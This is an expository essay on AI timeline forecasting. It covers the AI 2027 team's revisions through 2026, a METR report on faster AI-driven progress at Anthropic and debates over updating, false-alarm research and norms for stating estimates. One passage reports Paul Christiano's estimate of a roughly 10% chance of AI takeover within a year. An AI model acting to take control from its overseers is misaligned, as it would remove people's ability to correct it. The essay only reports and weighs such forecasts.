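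The reporters were right about the direction of the change, since both forecasters had moved to later dates, Kokotajlo by more than the nine months that had passed. The group accepted some of the blame because it had made the mistaken comparison easy by not displaying its old medians or its new mode prominently. It switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings because Lifland thought journalists would keep assuming that the numbers belonged to the best-known author.

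Kokotajlo and colleagues had already tried to prevent the main misunderstanding. The note saying that 2027 was their mode had been on the scenario's front page since 22 November 2025, more than six weeks before most of these articles. A caveat on a website evidently does little to prevent misunderstanding when people repeat the title without visiting the site. In reply to another critic, a member of the team conceded that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer at the launch, or taken the time to move the story to a later year.

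Some readers complained that the title no longer matched the forecast. One commenter thought most people didn't know the authors had changed their views, and that when they finally heard the new dates, they would suspect the authors of changing the prediction after the fact to fit the evidence. The commenter suggested loudly renaming the scenario something like "If AI was 2027". Another saw little to gain from a later year in the title. This commenter argued that nobody would hold the title against the authors if AI had clearly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that if it hadn't, "AI 2029" would have been no better.

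### Earlier dates again

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed direction and moved their median dates for AGI, meaning Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median became around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

They gave several reasons for shortening their timelines. METR had released a new version of its time horizons, and recent models had kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting even earlier dates.

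One of Kokotajlo's reasons was a judgement rather than a measurement. He had thought the Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered the task length to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time. His median moved by about a year and a half, so this judgement could account for more than a third of the change.

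News of the revision didn't reach everyone at once. Also in April, a commentary in the Observer still reported that the authors had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. That range was not far from their new medians, but readers would have thought the group was moving towards later dates.

The next update came on 16 August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave new dates for the Automated Coder and made clear that these assumed AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. Their medians for this milestone had moved as follows:

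| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% and 90% dates in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |

The Automated Coder dates shouldn't be added to the record of AGI dates, because they refer to a different milestone. In January, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and in August his median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. Treating them as one series would make his forecast seem to have moved by three years, but his date for the Automated Coder had moved by about two.

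The August update also introduced a method that depends much less on the shape of the time-horizon curve. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. His overall median, which drew on a fuller model and other methods, was six months earlier.

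The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which may be too high. The employee surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

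Forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same three people chose the inputs and used the same model for everything else.

### Does a missed date discredit a whole field?

Many people who worry about AI also worry about crying wolf. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum explained this concern in 2023, when politicians and well-known scientists had just begun to speak publicly about extinction. Its author thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, so by 2028 the alarm might look silly and embarrass politicians who had staked their reputations on it. If the danger came later, people would by then have stopped listening to warnings.

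One reader replied that AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 even if the danger was still decades away, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The author agreed that this was plausible. Another reader expected the opposite, because people who used AI every day without coming to harm would conclude that the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful.

In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, someone asked whether *AI 2027* gave such an early date because its authors believed it or because they wanted to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. A commenter defended giving early dates extra attention, because governments would need to act now if those dates were right, but expected many people to remember only that AI safety researchers had confidently predicted AGI within a few years. *How I hope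 the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* warned that a crash in AI investment could also damage effective altruism's reputation.

Weather forecasters have long faced a version of this problem, because a sensible warning system gives many false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students played a company that keeps roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, even though most warnings given at 25% will be false alarms. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AGI within three years may likewise be right to call for preparations that will probably turn out to be early.

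Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the 354 students received nightly forecasts, and that some also got advice on whether to salt. Students trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate. Cutting false alarms slightly below the usual level brought no significant improvement, and very low rates also led to worse decisions. Telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms did.

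*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) also provides evidence from real disasters, comparing American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. This is the pattern one would expect if people ignore warnings after too many false alarms, but the study didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

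Later research is mixed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a tornado warning. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms predicted whether people took protective action. It didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, so it isn't clear how past false alarms affected their response. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual share didn't predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still respond to them.

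The comparison with AI has serious limits. People in a tornado zone hear many warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right. AI forecasters name dates years ahead, and people may dispute whether the milestone has arrived. The danger also passes after a false tornado alarm, while AI that falls short of a forecast may still be far more capable than it was at the time of the forecast. Finally, everyone knows that tornadoes happen, but nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, so no earlier correct warning can restore people's trust after a false one.

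Most importantly, none of this research tests whether one forecaster's miss discredits others. Tornado warnings in the United States come from a single agency, whereas hundreds of people forecast when AGI will arrive, and they disagree. If 2027 ends without AGI, critics may treat *AI 2027* as the whole field's prediction, although many researchers expected AGI in the 2030s or later. Whether the public would accept that treatment probably depends on how well people can tell the forecasters apart. Even journalists who followed the story closely confused two of the scenario's authors.

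Sceptics face a similar risk. Trainor and colleagues describe research linking trust in the weather service to missed events as well as false alarms. A sceptic who repeatedly and wrongly assures the public that AI progress is about to stall gives people a reason to stop listening. So does one who raises false alarms by predicting a crash in AI investment every year.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experimental study, has the most useful result for AI forecasters. It found that people were more likely to act on warnings that gave probabilities than on flat recommendations, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of both. The *AI 2027* website gave probabilities from the start, but people who knew only the title saw a year without a probability.

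## The revisions of November 2026, and how to tell whether a community revises well

On 5 November 2026 METR, which measures AI abilities, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Within three weeks several of the best-known AI forecasters had announced earlier dates, including the *AI 2027* team, which had already brought its dates forward in April and August. Others replied that these forecasters had moved too late, too far or on the wrong evidence. Dated posts and interviews show what everyone said. The methods for judging whether the forecasters revised well come from probability theory and economics, and nobody seems to have applied them to AI forecasters yet.

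### What METR found, and what readers could check

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and examined staff surveys, computing budgets and test scores for unreleased models. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Zvi quotes their finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

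METR estimated that the overall rate had doubled, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a right answer. METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

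Readers could check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. In a text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German, METR concedes that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the METR team also disagreed among themselves.

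Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to look inside them. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but it matters more than usual because readers can't redo the analysis.

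They could at least argue about the published scores. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord thought the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Both points can be right, in which case outsiders have weaker evidence for the conclusion than METR had.

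### Who moved their dates

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took it to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later than this. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

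Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median for it had been around 2030. Now everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development much.

The team reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations, for example of the share of Anthropic's research that AI already does, put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team also filtered the simulated futures from its existing model, keeping only those in which the speed-up matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had a speed-up that large, so this method relies on combinations of settings that he had considered unlikely.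 The dates became later when the team also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues discussed why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

How far a surprising report should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before and how much they trust the source. Suppose a reader thinks METR was four times as likely to report a doubling if it was real as if it wasn't. If that reader had given the doubling a 20% chance, they should now give it 50%, since the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. A reader who had given it 4% should now give it only 14%. If the first reader trusted METR less, and thought it only twice as likely to report a real doubling as a false one, they should give it 33%.

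People who had really thought the speed-up 4% likely would therefore have needed strong trust in METR, other evidence, or doubts about their own model to accept it. The AI Futures Project cited other evidence and said its model had been wrong. That can be a good reason for a large revision, but part of the change then came from losing confidence in the old forecast. A reader who never relied on that model has less reason to revise their views.

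Other people gave new estimates in the same few weeks:

| Who | What would happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI companies build superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 |
| Zvi | SAR in 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% |
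| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | Same | About 20% |

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%. He said it would be well above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could keep their models and research from being stolen. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi observed that the world Christiano described was close to the one he might have described in 2016, "except for the timing".

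Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models are less productive than they look because they can't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, he defended an essay in which he said he expected superintelligence by 2030. He had come to this view without giving up his old criticism, and still thought it "totally wrong" to look at a current model and assume it could automate all white-collar work.

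Erdil's median for full automation of work remained 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that either one warranted a serious plan.

These statements aren't independent evidence. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project were all responding largely to one report whose best evidence they hadn't seen. A day after Christiano's interview, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" and were contributing to Häggström's own shift to shorter timelines. Counting Häggström as another alarmed expert therefore partly counts Christiano again, much as in an information cascade. Some of the people involved are also close. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and publicly endorsed its conclusion,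 is married to Christiano.

### Too late, too fast, or on the wrong evidence

Zvi thought many of these revisions were overdue. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up alongside its Claude Opus 5.5 model, and staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that internal progress was very fast. Zvi had already written in *AI #190*, in mid-October, that expected dates for self-improving AI kept moving closer. Zvi made only minor changes after the report and was surprised that it surprised so many people. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and later said he had been seriously wrong.

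The people who waited have a reasonable defence. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so outsiders had grounds to discount its account of its own progress. METR had much less to gain from the same conclusion, so its agreement was stronger evidence than another statement from the company. This defence doesn't work for anyone who already believed Anthropic but hadn't thought through the implications.

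Zvi also worried that some people had begun to make the opposite mistake, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a realistic possibility. A good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thought the overreaction was the larger problem. He had first tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. By 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position, as he wrote in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026). He accepted that Anthropic had sped up but disputed the cause and the consequences.

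His first objection was about scope. METR studied how far AI is automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. For example, an AI company may lack the data to train models for work outside AI research. If that was someone's reason for expecting superintelligence late, METR's findings gave them no reason to change their mind.

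Tadepalli also thought METR's public findings were consistent with another cause of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli considered such an increase very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If so, AI could still have indirectly caused the extra spending, but it would directly account for much less than 80% of the speed-up.

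His third objection concerned researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of seven and now thought it absurd. His calculations imply that making every researcher *s* times as fast is worth about as much as employing *s*² times as many, since extra people working in parallel add less and less. If the factor were seven, AI would be worth as much as having 49 times the staff, and Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of the headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3.

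The two surveys asked different questions, and OpenAI's compared new models with an older one rather than with no AI. But they show how much the answer depends on the wording. Tadepalli suspected that few people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would also say it makes them 1,100% more productive, though the two figures are equivalent.

Evidence from other companies also looked less dramatic. Mother Jones reports that on 18 November OpenAI released richer data than Anthropic had and, on a measure close to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Tadepalli added that Google DeepMind had caught up in public benchmarks although its research looked no more automated than OpenAI's, which would be odd if AI assistance now determined which company leads. He called the community's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", contrasting them with the alarm over METR's report.

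In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantified the gap between benchmarks and real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a correction in AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

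Part of that gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also grants that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. But a company could speed up its research considerably by giving AI thousands of ten-minute jobs, so Naam's data on task length count against forecasts of long autonomous projects more than against METR's estimate.

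### Changes with no predictable direction

If a forecaster can predict which way their estimate will move, they should move it now. More exactly, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is:

p(today) = expected value of p(tomorrow)

Suppose a forecaster gives the SAR a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, and a report is due next month. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the report will be alarming, which would raise her estimate to 75%. If it isn't alarming, she has to lower her estimate to 25%, because 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%. If she plans to stay at 40% after a report that isn't alarming, her current estimate is too low.

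Zvi's complaint applies this rule. He asked people what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Someone who was 90% sure it would be alarming should have made most of the upward revision beforehand, and been ready to revise down by nine times the remaining rise if the report was reassuring.

The rule allows rises and falls to differ in size and frequency. A forecaster who gives an event a 4% chance can go up by 96 points but down by only four, so a rational record may contain many small falls and one very large rise. The rule also allows everyone to move the same way at once, as they should when good evidence is new to all of them. The November revisions are therefore compatible with perfect forecasting, even though so many went in the same direction. The rule applies to sceptics too. Anyone who would have taken a modest METR estimate as proof that progress was slowing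 should have moved towards earlier dates when the estimate was high.

Tadepalli's charge of asymmetry is easier to examine through the OpenAI report. Suppose someone at 50% would have risen to 60% if OpenAI had also found a doubling, and thought a doubling was as likely as not. When OpenAI found only a small increase, this person should have fallen to 40%. If they had thought a doubling only 20% likely, they should have fallen only to 47.5%. A muted response may therefore be right, but only for someone who expected OpenAI's result before seeing it.

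### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned a similar idea into a test that can be run on a list of past probabilities. They observe that good evidence should, on average, make people more certain. Someone whose estimate keeps swinging without getting closer to 0 or 1 is probably reacting to noise.

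Here, *movement* means the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

Consider an invented record of one person's probability that the SAR arrives before 2029:

| Estimate | Change | Squared change | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
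|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | – | – | 0.2400 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.1275 |
| 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2100 |
| 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |

Total movement is 0.145, but the forecaster ends exactly as uncertain as they began, so the reduction is zero. This looks like overreaction. To see why it proves nothing, let p be the old estimate and q the new one. A little algebra gives the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction for a single step:

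(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

If the forecaster can't predict the change q − p, its expected value is zero and so is the expected excess. But the excess in any one case depends on the news. The forecaster who is at 40% before a report has an excess of 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 if it is alarming and 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03 if it isn't. She behaves rationally both times, and the average is 0.3 × 0.07 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0. A critic who looked only at forecasters after alarming reports would wrongly accuse her of overreacting.

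Only an average over many separate questions can distinguish luck from a habit. In this example the excess typically varies by about 0.046 around zero, so estimating its average to within 0.01 would take about 84 independent questions. If 200 forecasters all revised the same estimate after reading METR's report, their revisions would count as much closer to one observation than to 200.

Across many unrelated questions, too much movement suggests that people overreact and later have to reverse course, while too little suggests that they underreact and have to keep moving in the same direction. On a single topic, the sign of the excess is ambiguous because the formula counts every rise from below 50% as excess. People who started far too low and crept up for years would therefore look much like people who overreacted.

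The test also can't be used to judge the most prominent revision. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. At 50%, 1 − 2p is zero, so his movement would exactly equal his reduction in uncertainty whatever his new estimate was.

### Dates that recede without error

Both rules apply to the probability of a fixed event, such as "the SAR exists before 2029", but most public records consist of median dates, which can drift in a predictable direction even when the forecaster makes no mistake.

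Suppose someone thinks AGI has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, meaning that at any moment before it arrives, the chance of it arriving soon is the same as ever. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*). This falls to one half when *t* = ln 2/0.1 ≈ 6.9 years. As long as AGI doesn't arrive, nothing about the calculation changes, so the median always lies 6.9 years ahead:

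| Date of forecast, if AGI hasn't arrived | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Late 2033 | 50% |
| Start of 2030 | Late 2036 | 33% |
| Start of 2033 | Late 2039 | 10% |

This forecaster would have been rational all along, even though critics could rightly say that the forecast always puts AGI seven years away. The last column appears to fall predictably too, but only because the table leaves out the cases in which AGI has arrived. From the start of 2027, there is a 26% chance that AGI arrives within three years, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 74% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 33%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the original 50%.

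Anyone who reads old forecasts of AGI before AGI exists sees only the second kind of case. Forecast dates that keep moving later are therefore weak evidence of bias, unless they move faster than the forecaster's own probability distribution implies. A sceptic's median date can move later for the same reason.

### Testing the November revisions

If Zvi is right that people had been responding too weakly to evidence of faster progress, and they still are, their estimates will tend to keep moving towards earlier dates after November. If Tadepalli is right that they overreacted to METR, their estimates will tend to drift back. To tell which is happening, someone would have to record the same people's probabilities for the same events at the end of October, at the end of November and again in spring 2027. Even then, a real surprise in early 2027 could move everyone's estimates in the same direction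 and hide either tendency.

The existing records are too short to show whether a forecaster habitually moves too slowly. Kokotajlo moved his dates later three times in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, but six tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails at most once about 19% of the time, so his pattern could be chance.

A forecaster can meet these standards perfectly and still be badly wrong, because the standards cover how estimates change, not where they start. The chance of a SAR in 2027 depends on facts about Anthropic's research that the company has redacted. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, who accepts METR's conclusion, also wants far more and better concrete evidence, and Naam, who reads the evidence very differently, asks Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If it did, forecasters on both sides could say before seeing the figures which results would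 change their estimates, and by how much.

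## Norms for stating an estimate

People can't judge whether someone revised an estimate well unless they know exactly what that person originally said. Most public statements of AI timelines are too vague for that. Researchers and forum writers have proposed norms to make them clearer, mostly by having forecasters disclose more, though some people would rather everyone quoted fewer numbers. Proponents support each norm mainly with arguments and examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI forecasters who follow these norms are more accurate or better understood.

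### The milestone, the statistic and the date

Naming these three things takes a sentence and prevents many false comparisons. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short 2026 LessWrong post, explains why "two years" is ambiguous even among people who agree on what AGI is. Its author first took such numbers to be averages, but the average waiting time is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. People could instead mean the average over the cases in which AGI does arrive, or the median, which the author thinks is more common.

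Stating a median does not always work either, because someone who thinks there is a 55% chance that AGI never comes has no median date. That person could still truthfully say "around 2035, if it happens", so the post suggests mentioning any substantial chance of "never" alongside the date. An estimate should also include the date it was made, because readers may come across it months after the forecaster has abandoned it. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute date their forecasts and define their milestones in detail, but people seldom do either in conversation.

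Making a milestone more precise can make it less relevant. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) forecast "transformative AI", which he loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One reader objected that people might argue for years over whether AI could take over. Ord replied that a milestone such as "AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs" is easier to check but less useful for judging how long people have to prepare. Forecasters using that milestone also have to consider the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal reasons. A forecaster can instead give two dates, one for the event that matters and one for a checkable event that should happen at about the same time.

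### A distribution instead of a year

Ord mainly proposes that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume many of their peers are mistaken. Another is that individual experts give wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

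Ord thought a policymaker who really understood this forecast would summarise it as having no idea when such AI will come. That undersells it, but Ord considered it a better summary than "four years", which nearly everyone would hear as three to five. He also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

| When transformative AI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
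| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would be planning for the wrong one about two times in three.

The main drawback of giving an estimate as a distribution is that most people don't talk that way. One reader asked Ord what to tell friends who would need a long explanation to follow a distribution. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, much as American colleges report the middle range of their students' test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of their friends. A LessWrong commenter on *Broad Timelines* had often heard even good reasoners talk as though the median were the whole estimate.

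Ord expected some government ministers to treat a wide range as permission to believe whichever date they liked. He compared this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Forecasters who want to avoid looking wrong may also be drawn to a range like "some time in the next century". Ord's own 80% interval ran from three to 100 years, but he also gave a median of 2038, so readers can tell when he thought the odds were even.

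One reader accepted the case for broad timelines but thought most people working on AI risk should still focus on short ones. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. In the reader's view, work done now would make more difference if timelines were short, because few people are working on the problem and the danger would be greater. Plans for the near future are also easier to make, and the reader expected them to be more useful if AI came late than long-term plans would be if it came early.

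Ord agreed that governments and academics should prepare more for an early arrival. He was less sure that people already working on AI risk should, because he thought they might be neglecting slow projects such as founding a research field. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Using the reader's probabilities, with full automation of AI research as the deadline, it keeps only about half. Much of their disagreement about what to work on therefore comes from their different probabilities, and nobody could have seen this if each had given a single year. The objection is also about how to act on a distribution, since a person can state a broad one and still spend most of their time on its early end.

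### Whose judgement it is

Clarke, who surveyed people about whom they defer to on AI timelines, proposed that anyone without a view of their own should name their source and explain how they used it. His main worry was double counting. He also worried that people who keep hearing the same dates may think the question is nearly settled, that friends may converge on a date for no good reason, and that people can avoid checking whether their method of deferring makes sense if they never have to describe it.

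He offered three sample wordings. In the first, the speaker has put their own numbers into Cotra's model after 30 minutes' thought and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. In the second, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. The third is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to."

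These sentences are short but can be embarrassing to say, and there is little sign that the norm caught on. One commenter had spent a year asking people online where their dates came from, and most didn't answer. The commenter also recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter questioned a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen opinions had provided little more evidence than one.

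Following the norm also requires people to know when they are deferring. Another commenter pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted to often doing this. A third commenter described "anti-deference", in which people who distrust Gary Marcus become surer that AGI is near because he says it isn't. A full disclosure would therefore include whose views the forecaster discounts and how far the forecaster moved in response to other people's views, since some people use "defer" for adopting another person's number and others for moving a little towards it.

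A related norm is to report one's independent impression separately from one's all-things-considered estimate. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends that people keep track of both, be willing to state their independent impression even when experts disagree with it, and always say which of the two they are giving.

*EA Concepts*, a collection of short explanations for effective altruists, shows how information is lost when people adjust their estimates before stating them. Aaron and Max each estimate the chance of rain, and each plans to average his estimate with his friend's. Aaron says 60%. Max privately thinks 80%, so he averages the two and says 70%. Aaron then averages 60% with 70% and ends at 65%. If Max had said 80% first and adjusted afterwards, both would have ended at 70%. Aaron lost half of Max's information because Max's 70% already included Aaron's estimate.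 The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* likewise argues that groups can be more accurate when members keep track of what seemed right to them before they learned that experts disagree.

Stating two numbers is easy, but keeping them separate is hard. Readers of MichaelA's post expected the two to influence each other over time. The reader who wanted people to focus on short timelines usually states probabilities close to their own impression, to avoid starting a cascade. They explained that deferring to others would give a somewhat wider range and a later median. But they had formed their impression by talking to many people and found it hard to remove those people's influence. Hinton's pair of risk estimates is still the clearest public example of the norm.

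### How much work lies behind it

Readers can't tell from a forecast date alone how much work went into it. In *Reasoning Transparency*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) of Open Philanthropy explains how to write so that readers can tell how much a document should change their minds. He recommends opening with the main conclusions, identifying the considerations that matter most to those conclusions, and saying how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be a careful reading of studies, a quick skim, an expert's opinion, or "a vague impression", as long as the author says which.

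His examples include a review with a warning that it took less than an hour. In a report on AI timelines, he gave a 70% interval of about 10 to 120 years and called it "unstable and uncertain". He explained that he had done no literature search because he had followed the field since 2011. In another report, on consciousness, he warned that he had held his main assumptions before he began. An AI forecaster could do the same by saying, "I already expected AGI soon when I started looking into this."

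In his 2016 estimate for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky also stated how firmly he held each number, which a probability alone doesn't show. He held his 10% figure only "with moderate robustness", and added a figure of at least 1% "with high robustness".

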